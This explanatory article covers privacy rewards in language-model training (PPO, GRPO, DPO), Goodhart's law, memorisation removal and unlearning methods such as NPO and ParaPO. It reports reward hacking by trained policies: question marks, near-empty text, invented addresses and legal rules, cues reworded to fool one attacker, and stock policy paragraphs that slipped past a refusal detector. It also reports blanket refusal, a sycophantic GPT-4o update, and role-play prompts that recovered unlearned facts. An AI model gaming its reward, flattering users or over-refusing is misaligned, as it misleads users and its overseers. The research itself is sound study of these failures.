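# Over-optimising a privacy reward with PPO and DPO

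## Privacy rewards, PPO, DPO and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Some models expose people by repeating addresses and phone numbers from their training data. Others, when asked to rewrite a blog post to hide its author's identity, leave in turns of phrase or passing remarks that reveal it. One remedy is to train the model further using an automatic privacy score. A program rates each text, and training adjusts the model so that highly rated texts become more likely.

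The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* that predicts those choices, and train the language model to score well on it. Privacy work uses the same method with a different score.

The model being trained is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable weights. Training starts from the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model with which the policy is compared throughout training. The reference policy has usually undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on worked examples of the task. The automatic score is the *privacy reward*. Most projects pair it with a *utility reward*, which rises as a text keeps its meaning or usefulness, because an empty text would score well on privacy alone.

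Nobody can measure privacy directly, because it depends on what every future reader might work out. The reward is therefore a *proxy*, a score that training maximises in place of the goal. If the proxy mistakenly gives an output a high score, training reinforces that output as strongly as if the score were correct.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control events. The most quoted version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, credits this wording to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and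 its proxy under optimisation, and they classify these effects by cause.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. Out of a thousand rewrites of a blog post, the one that leaves an attacker model least certain ranks first partly because of noise in that attacker's predictions.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, an authorship score that works on full-length film reviews may be uninformative on a four-word text.

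In the *causal* variant, an intervention changes the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, if the overlap score is case-sensitive, writing a memorised address in capital letters lowers its overlap with the original but leaves the address legible.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own aims makes the proxy a poor measure of the goal. A stalker who learns which attacker model supplied the reward can train a different attacker on the anonymiser's output.

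Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, calls it the easiest to beat. These statements are compatible because a designer can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how much to discount a high score, even though the score remains inexact. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

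How much harm can plain noise do? Write the proxy as $M = G + \varepsilon$, with the goal $G$ and the error $\varepsilon$ independent and normally distributed. The expected goal at a given score $m$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(m - \mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If the error varies as much as the goal does, each extra point of proxy score raises the goal by only half a point on average, but the goal never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to argue that ordinary noise cannot explain the paper's measurements, in which the goal rose and then declined as the proxy score kept rising.

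A different kind of error or a different Goodhart mechanism must be responsible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes one possibility, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Goal and proxy then correlate negatively among the top scores, so selecting harder on the proxy makes the outcome worse. A privacy scorer would have errors of this sort if it scored a few strange texts, such as a row of question marks, far too high.

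### What the privacy rewards measure

*Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (Kassem, 2023) aims to stop models from reciting passages of their training data by rewarding distance from the true passage. One version of the reward is 100 minus SacreBLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared runs of words and treats all words alike. In Kassem's example, a model reproduces a sentence containing a woman's name, street address and phone number, changing only the street name. The output is still 84.92 per cent similar to the original, so the distance is about 15 out of 100, and this figure does not reflect that the phone number is intact. White space and endlessly repeated words are about as distant from a secret as text can be, and Kassem observed policies learning to produce both.

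Other rewards concern style. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and some programs produce embeddings in which texts by the same author lie close together. *TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) rewards a rewrite when its embedding is far from that of the original. This reward doesn't cover content, so a rewrite can score well and still name the author's employer. It also doesn't cover stylistic habits that the embedding misses but another attribution program detects.

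An attacker model can also supply the reward. *AgentStealth* (2025) bases the reward on how often a model fails to recover a personal attribute from the anonymised text, and *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) favours rewrites that lead such a model to make few confident guesses. This *training attacker* is closer to the real threat than word overlap is. But in both systems the attacker is the fine-tuned model from which the policy started, so a more capable reader may succeed where it fails. The score also does not cover attributes that the attacker was not set to guess. *GRASP* uses eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, but not health or political views. The natural check is a *held-out attacker*, a model that played no part in training.

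The difficulty for an assistant that writes emails or fills in forms for a user is deciding which facts to include. A food allergy belongs in a note to a caterer but not in one to a landlord. Privacy scholars call this standard *contextual integrity*. A designer can list the items to share and to withhold for each task, then count how many of each appear in the output. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on about 700 synthetic examples with varied disclosure norms substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while maintaining task performance. The count's accuracy depends on the lists, though, and it misses facts that the reader can infer from permitted ones. If it works by matching strings, it also misses paraphrases.

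Because silence does well on most of these measures, designers usually maximise a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = w_p\, r_{\text{privacy}}(x,y) + w_u\, r_{\text{utility}}(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the text the policy writes. The weights fix an exchange rate between privacy and usefulness. Loiseau and colleagues add the two parts equally, while Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh give privacy 0.9 and utility 0.1, with a minimum utility score as a safeguard.

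### Proximal policy optimisation

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and video games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper applying it to language models. For text, each token is an action, which the policy chooses based on the prompt and the tokens so far. One round of training goes as follows.

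1. The current policy writes a text $y$ for each input $x$ in a batch.
2. The reward function rates each finished text and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, which the algorithm credits to the last token.
3. At every token the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty, $\beta\,(\log p_t - \log q_t)$. Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $t$, in view of the input and the tokens already written, and $q_t$ is the probability that the reference policy gives to the same token.
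4. A second network, the *value network* $V$, predicts how much reward is still to come from each point in the text. Comparing its predictions with what actually arrived gives each token an *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$, positive if things went better than predicted.
5. The algorithm changes the weights to make tokens with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far the probabilities can usefully move.

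Then the new policy writes a fresh batch, and the round repeats.

The penalty in step 3 is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The deductions, summed over each text and averaged over many texts, equal $\beta$ times the divergence of the policy from the reference. For example, if the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.05, the log-ratio is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and with $\beta = 0.2$ the deduction is 0.46. That is nearly half the available score if the reward runs from 0 to 1, but very little if it runs from 0 to 100, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the range of the reward.

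The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, that a policy maximising the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, the human raters judged style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances from the reference, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most two per cent per step, to steer the divergence towards a target.

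The advantages in step 4 build on one-step surprises. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ after the deduction, and $s_t$ the text up to that point, then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, at most 1, discount what happens further on.

Step 5 uses the ratio $\rho_t = p_t / p_t^{\text{old}}$, which compares the token's probability after the change with its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

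$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and going beyond 0.12 brings no further gain, so the push stops there. This allows several passes over one batch without wrecking the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

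Clipping in PPO keeps the policy close to its previous version, but many small steps can still take it far from where it started. Clipping therefore cannot replace the KL penalty, because only the penalty measures distance from the fixed reference.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The value network is usually about as large as the policy, and it has a hard job, since the score arrives only with the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project to train models on mathematics problems, introduced GRPO to do without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ texts for the same input, and every token in text $i$ receives the same advantage,

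$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Under GRPO, four rewrites with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but moves the KL term from the reward into the training objective. It estimates this term token by token as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is never negative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a text's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other samples for that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question, while Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh drew eight per text.

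When the rewrites in a group hardly differ, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the small differences in their privacy scores, including those caused by scorer error. For example, rewards of 0.702, 0.704, 0.706 and 0.708 produce exactly the same advantages as the four above. If all the rewards tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward.

### What the penalised objective asks for

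PPO and GRPO both pursue, by trial and error, the maximum of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This maximum has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take it from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

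The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the reference policy with each text's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

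Suppose the reference policy writes a particular faithful rewrite with probability 0.2 and a near-empty one with probability 0.001, and a privacy score that ignores meaning gives them 0.6 and 1.0. The faithful rewrite starts out 200 times as likely as the near-empty one. With $\beta = 0.2$, the score gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the near-empty rewrite by $e^{0.4/0.2} \approx 7.4$, so the faithful one is still about 27 times as likely. With the same flawed score but $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is $e^{0.4/0.05} \approx 2981$, and the near-empty rewrite becomes about 15 times as likely as the faithful one.

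Computing $\pi^*$ directly is out of the question, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. PPO and GRPO approach it by sampling.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

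They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With $y_w$ for the preferred text, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the model reads $P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and in the difference it cancels. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to $y$. The weights that make the observed preferences most probable are then the ones that minimise the DPO loss, an average over all the pairs:

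$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

$h_\theta$ acts as an *implicit reward*, so DPO needs no separate reward model. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected text, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred text relative to that of the rejected text, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly.

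DPO trains on a fixed collection of preference pairs. In ordinary RLHF, people supply the preferences. Loiseau and colleagues had no human judgements of authorship, so they sampled two rewrites of each text from the SFT model and used the reward from their PPO runs to pick the winner. DPO training does not use the scorer again, because the policy generates no new text to rate. In PPO, the scorer rates the policy's latest outputs throughout training, however odd they are.

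Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh regard this as a weakness, because the policy learns only from rewrites that another model produced and cannot try out better ones. It also offers some protection, because the score's blind spots can affect training only through the pairs. But the loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can still shift the probabilities of texts outside the collection, which were never scored.

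### Over-optimisation, trade-off and failed optimisation

*Over-optimisation* is further training that raises the proxy while the intended goal stops improving or gets worse. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy may score just as well on fresh inputs, because the fault is in the measure, which no longer tracks the goal. He cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model passed its offline tests but validated nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

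Diagnosing over-optimisation of a privacy reward requires comparing the training score, the success rate of a held-out attacker and a separate measure of usefulness. Neither a loss of usefulness nor a final model that leaks private information proves over-optimisation. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's experiments illustrate the possibilities because they removed parts of their reward one at a time and tested every version against GLM-5, a stronger model that had no role in training.

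*Exploitation* means that the policy raises its score by using a flaw in the reward. One version of the reward penalised only the training attacker's correct guesses. The policy could satisfy it by keeping a revealing cue and rewording it just enough to mislead that one attacker. After training with this version, GLM-5 guessed 43.0 per cent of attributes correctly on the harder of two test sets, compared with 37.7 per cent with the full reward. The policy trained with this version also preserved more of the original meaning, so it probably edited less, which may explain some of the gap.

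In an ordinary *privacy–utility trade-off*, the privacy score reflects real privacy, but more privacy means less utility. This happens when the policy trained on the full reward revises its own rewrite over several rounds. On the main test set, further rounds lowered GLM-5's accuracy from 26.0 to 19.5 per cent and the utility score from 0.815 to 0.683. A user may find that loss of utility too large, but results from the held-out attacker confirm that the privacy gain is real.

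In *failed optimisation*, the privacy score does not improve. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh dropped the attacker's confidence from the reward and counted only exposed attributes, rewrites in a group often tied on privacy. GLM-5 guessed 62.6 per cent of attributes from the resulting rewrites and 62.0 per cent from the original texts. Utility was 0.992, so the policy was hardly editing. Training had made privacy worse, since the SFT model started at 38.8 per cent. This may be because, when privacy scores tie, rewards within a group differ only in the small utility term, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also offer another explanation, that the cruder reward did not penalise exposed attributes unless the attacker was fully certain. That would make the case closer to exploitation. Tracking the privacy score during training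 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Near-empty texts are hard to classify as exploitation or a trade-off. When Loiseau and colleagues removed the utility reward, their policies wrote texts of only a few words. Such texts also give a held-out attacker almost nothing to work with, so they would pass a test of privacy alone. They count as exploitation if the designer wanted readable text but the score didn't account for that. If the score did include usefulness, and the designer knowingly gave it so little weight that near-empty texts scored highest, they would be a trade-off, though one that hardly anybody would choose.

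## Training a model not to repeat memorised text

A language model that has memorised a passage will often continue it word for word when given the preceding words. Software can block exact copies, but near-copies with a word or two changed get through. Kassem used PPO to train models to avoid both. The 2023 experiment used models that are tiny by present standards, but Kassem recorded how the policy's behaviour changed during training.

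The models were three versions of GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, so anyone can look up the true continuation of a passage. Kassem took 15,000 Pile passages from a set designed to be easy to extract, and kept 1,500 for testing. The model received 50 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 50. The reward was the dissimilarity between its continuation and the true one, measured with SacreBLEU. The KL coefficient was 0.2.

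The reference policy was the original GPT-Neo, which recites memorised text. It gives a memorised continuation a high probability, so the KL penalty penalises the policy for giving up the recitation as well as for writing nonsense. The penalty was probably small compared with the reward. If the reward ran from 0 to 100, a policy that made each of the 50 tokens ten times as likely as the reference does would lose about 23 points, while a policy that completely stopped reciting a passage could gain nearly 100.

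### From capital letters to question marks

Early in training, the policy wrote the memorised text in all capitals or all lower case. Kassem reports that this did not reduce similarity. Next it changed single words and numbers, then several words at once, and later replaced whole phrases with similar ones. When training went on too long, the continuations lost their connection with the original meaning, and some consisted of question marks or a single repeated word.

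Kassem tracked fluency with *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case the model before training. Lower perplexity is supposed to be better. The table gives average dissimilarity on the test passages, then perplexity. Before training, the 125M model had a dissimilarity of 59.63 and a perplexity of 3.85. The 2.7B model, which had memorised far more, had a dissimilarity of 27.18 and a perplexity of 1.92.

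| Reward | 125M, 8 epochs | 125M, 12 epochs | 125M, 16 epochs | 2.7B, 4 epochs | 2.7B, 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU distance | 71.77 / 4.43 | 82.87 / 5.25 | 87.78 / 6.55 | 71.47 / 6.10 | 83.09 / 8.42 |
| SacreBLEU distance and perplexity | 70.69 / 4.41 | 78.32 / 4.83 | 84.35 / 5.93 | 80.84 / 8.60 | 88.67 / 12.53 |
| BERTScore distance | 64.45 / 3.94 | 67.70 / 4.01 | 68.61 / 4.11 | 61.79 / 4.46 | 75.09 / 6.76 |

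With the plain SacreBLEU reward, the 125M model gained 11.1 points of dissimilarity between epochs 8 and 12, while perplexity rose by 0.82. Over the next four epochs, it gained only 4.9 points while perplexity rose by 1.30, which is more than three times the increase in perplexity per point of dissimilarity. Kassem therefore chose, for each model, the number of epochs that seemed to balance dissimilarity and perplexity.

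BERTScore compares texts by the embeddings of their words in context. Rewarding distance on it kept the small model's perplexity between 3.94 and 4.11, partly because this reward changed the policy less. On the 2.7B model, eight epochs gave a dissimilarity of 75.09 at a perplexity of 6.76, close to the 6.82 predicted at that dissimilarity by a straight line between the two SacreBLEU results. BERTScore had a real advantage on the 1.3B model, where it reached a dissimilarity of 68.47 at a perplexity of 2.95, against 72.10 at 3.65 with SacreBLEU. BERTScore also tends to rate a paraphrase as similar to its original, so distance on it rewards a change of meaning, which is desirable for a home address but for little else.

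Kassem also tried subtracting perplexity from the reward, giving it and dissimilarity a weight of 0.5 each. This helped the 125M model slightly. On the 2.7B model, perplexity after four epochs was 8.60, compared with 6.10 without the term. That difference may be chance, since there is only one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs. The term probably had little effect because the reward gained more from dissimilarity than it lost to perplexity. Between epochs 4 and 8, the 2.7B model's dissimilarity rose by 7.83, which added 3.9 points to the reward, and its perplexity rose by 3.93, which subtracted 2.0. The combined reward therefore went up even as perplexity reached 12.53.

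Training nevertheless reduced memorisation substantially. Kassem counted a continuation as memorised if it was at least 75 per cent similar to the original, a threshold from earlier work. The count fell from 1,036 of the 1,500 test passages to 321 for the 2.7B model, and from 910 to 497 for the 1.3B model. The protection was weaker when the attacker had more of the original text. When Kassem added the 100 preceding tokens to the prompt, the 2.7B model's average dissimilarity after BERTScore training was 44.62, compared with 61.79 for the short prompt. It had been 10.61 before training, so the longer prompt reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

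### Whether dissimilarity is privacy

Kassem illustrates the aim with a woman called Alice Green, who lives at 187 Bob Street. The trained model should complete "Alice green lives at" with "12 red street". This completion is fluent and hides the real address, so it does well on both of Kassem's measures. It is also false, and a reader couldn't tell that from the sentence. A stranger looking for Alice may end up at the home of whoever lives at 12 Red Street. The model could have protected Alice just as well by declining to answer.

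The invented address isn't exploitation, because Kassem wanted that result. The question marks are a clearer case of over-optimisation, because dissimilarity kept rising after the text had become useless. They still reveal nothing, though, like a near-empty rewrite.

The reward also applies to text that contains no personal information. The passages include code, news, logs and copyright notices, and Kassem notes that they carry no labels for personal information, so an unknown share of the measured gain is unrelated to privacy. In one sample, an Ohio court order refers to a forty-five-day appeal period. The trained model replaced this with an invented rule that a stay could end seven days after the order. Its output scored 87.6 for dissimilarity, with a perplexity of 1.97, barely above the 1.60 of the recited version. The output is excellent by the paper's measures, but anyone relying on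 it would be misled about the law.

### Perplexity as a check on fluency

For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t\Big),$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that the measuring model gives to token $t$. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Repetition is easy to predict, so repetitive text can have a low perplexity. Suppose a model gives the first question mark in a row a probability of 0.01 and each of the next 49 a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the row is about 1.22, which is lower than any average in Kassem's experiment. One of the paper's samples is almost as repetitive. After training, the continuation of a free-software notice is little more than "com" and asterisks, with a dissimilarity of 99.95 and a perplexity of 2.11, compared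 with 1.93 for the recited version.

Good text can also have high perplexity. The 2.7B model's perplexity was only 1.92 before training, largely because the model was completing passages it had memorised. Any departure from those passages raises perplexity, even a well-written paraphrase, so the rise to 4.46 under BERTScore doesn't by itself show a loss of fluency. For the same reason, a perplexity term in the reward pushes the policy back towards recitation. The term also adds little information, because the KL penalty already uses the same probabilities $q_t$.

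A later design replaces perplexity with a judge model. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) makes models forget famous algorithms to test whether they can rediscover them. The judge marks each answer on whether it discloses the target knowledge and whether it is fluent and understandable. A competent judge would fail the question marks but pass 12 Red Street, because a readable answer can still be false.

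### Word-matching rewards in newer models

Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad returned to the idea later in 2023 in *Preserving Privacy Through DeMemorization*. They kept PPO and the negative similarity reward, presented the method as a way to make a model unlearn data, and said the policy learns to paraphrase. The method therefore has the same problem with paraphrase, because a reworded text can still reveal the secret.

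Newer work mostly uses GRPO. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises words on a forbidden list. It proves that, under its assumptions, the probability of producing those words shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every iteration, approaching zero without reaching it. The guarantee covers only the words on the list.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tested privacy rewards by training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to withhold knowledge about a target while still answering questions on the surrounding topic. One reward checked only for listed words. Others added pressure against refusals, used a judge model to favour useful general answers that leaked nothing, or, for contrast, rewarded refusal.

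With the word-list reward, the smallest model (0.5B) refused or avoided the question in 98 per cent of held-out answers and hardly ever said anything useful. The largest model (7B) avoided the question in only 18 per cent and was nearly always informative about the broader topic, but half its answers revealed target knowledge. These figures are medians over ten targets, as marked by a separate judge model. With the judge's reward, 98 per cent of the 7B model's answers were useful and about 2 per cent leaked target knowledge.

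When training discouraged refusal, some models instead responded with stock paragraphs about AI policy. The refusal detector used in training missed these responses, but the later audit counted them as avoidance. The usual benchmark score did little to reveal such problems. For the 3B model, the word-list reward lowered the benchmark's measure of remembered knowledge by 0.316 and the refusal reward lowered it by 0.261. These are similar apparent improvements, even though the model trained to refuse was refusing nearly everything.

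Optimisation also failed for Balbastre and colleagues when they started from the ordinary 7B chat model. No run with the judge's reward learned anything, because nearly every sampled answer leaked and GRPO had no better one to reinforce. A short round of SFT on general answers solved the problem but did not remove the knowledge, since models given only that SFT still leaked in more than half of their answers.

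### Forgetting with a preference loss

If the developer knows which texts the model should forget, a more direct approach is to train the model to give them lower probability, which requires no score. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) did this in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* using *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less likely instead of more likely.

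This method has no point at which it stops lowering the probability of memorised text, because a probability can always be smaller. The algorithm keeps pushing on texts that the model has already stopped producing. Since the same weights serve everything else the model does, the model also loses its general ability and ends up producing gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse.

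Their remedy, NPO, starts from the DPO loss. A text to be forgotten can serve as the rejected answer, but there is no obvious preferred one, so they drop that half of the loss. Write $z$ for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is zero at the start and falls as the text becomes less likely. Averaged over the texts to be forgotten, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)\big].$$

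Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied, for each text, by the weight

$$W = \frac{2e^{\beta z}}{1 + e^{\beta z}}.$$

At the start $W = 1$, so NPO and gradient ascent make the same update. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 50-token passage, once the probability of each token has dropped by a little over a third, the passage is about ten billion times less likely than before and $W$ has fallen to 0.18. NPO's update is then less than a fifth the size of gradient ascent's. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

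A rough calculation shows how much this slows the collapse. Under gradient ascent, each step lowers $z$ by about the same amount, so the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. Under NPO, once $z$ is well below zero, each step lowers it by about $c\,e^{\beta z}$ for some constant $c$, which gives

$$z \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + c\beta t).$$

With NPO, each tenfold increase in training steps adds only a fixed amount of drift. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression with nearly unrelated inputs. Because the drift is so slow, the choice of stopping time matters much less.

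Zhang and colleagues tested their method on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters learned all of them and was then trained to forget some. The *forget quality* score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the resulting model and one that never saw the forgotten authors. They treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although a high p-value means only that the test detected no difference.

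When the model had two authors to forget, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. This is over-optimisation without a reward model. The proxy, a low probability for the forgotten text, kept improving while the model became less like one that had never seen that text. NPO's scores levelled off instead. With twenty authors to forget, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data achieved a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping the model useful.

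When asked about the authors it had been trained to forget, the NPO model gave fluent wrong answers in the style of the right ones. This is the same behaviour as in the 12 Red Street example, but it is easier to justify here because a model never trained on these authors would also guess. Training models to answer "I don't know" caused a different problem: they also gave that answer to questions about common knowledge.

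Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, restored the preferred answer. They found 16,000 passages that a model had memorised, had a larger model paraphrase them, and used DPO to make the paraphrases more likely than the originals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book passages that the model reproduced fell from 15.6 to 1.6 per cent, and copying in creative writing fell from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent. NPO reduced the book figure to zero, but it used that same collection for training, and copying in creative writing stayed about the same, at 17.7 per cent. ParaPO had a broader effect, but it also reduced the model's success at reciting famous books and poems on request from 26.5 to 1.5 per cent. This looks like an ordinary trade-off, because the training pairs don't distinguish a poem that a user asks for from a private letter.

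### Whether the information is gone

A low probability for one wording shows only that the model is unlikely to produce that wording, and Chen and colleagues claim no more than this for ParaPO. One version of the model follows an instruction that permits or forbids copying. When copying was permitted, it recited famous texts almost as well as before, and they conclude that the memorised text is still in the model. They add that ParaPO does not address memorised facts expressed in new words, which is a large omission for privacy.

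NPO has not done well in recent tests either. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used an attacker model to rephrase TOFU questions, for instance as an appeal to academic research or a role-play. Although NPO had scored highly on forget quality, these prompts recovered answers from the unlearned model nearly as often as from the original. An automatic judge counted the leaks and sometimes included plausible wrong answers, so the true rate is uncertain. Running the same attacks on a model never trained on those answers would show how much of the measured rate comes from guessing.

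Forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without a clever prompt. Many tests check only the model's single most likely answer, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) points to evidence that sampling answers at random from the model's probabilities can bring this knowledge back. Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that show similar forgetting on these tests can differ widely in what the model still writes when it answers freely.

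*Quantisation*, the rounding of a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can also bring back memorised text. Unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase changes smaller than the rounding step. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding generally brings back more memorised text than 8-bit rounding. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* reports that the size of the effect varies with the benchmark and the training objective. It also warns that a heavily compressed model may appear to have forgotten something when it has only become worse at answering.

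How much this matters depends on who has the weights. A company that serves the model itself can choose the precision and the sampling settings, so it mainly has to worry about prompts. Once the weights are public, anyone can round them to lower precision or train them further.

Further training is the hardest test of whether a model has forgotten facts. If the training material does not contain those facts but the model starts producing them again, they must have remained in its weights. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) instead retrains the model on the forgotten data. Since this would teach the facts to any model, it compares the resulting change with the change in models that had not previously been trained on the data.

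*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) applied benign further training to a model treated with NPO and an add-on meant to resist such training. Accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 15 to 58 per cent. The paper's own method, JensUn, held up much better. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of the five forgotten topics, the JensUn model correctly answered 9 of 60 questions on the other three. Rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits recovered none of the forgotten facts.

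## Measuring over-optimisation under PPO

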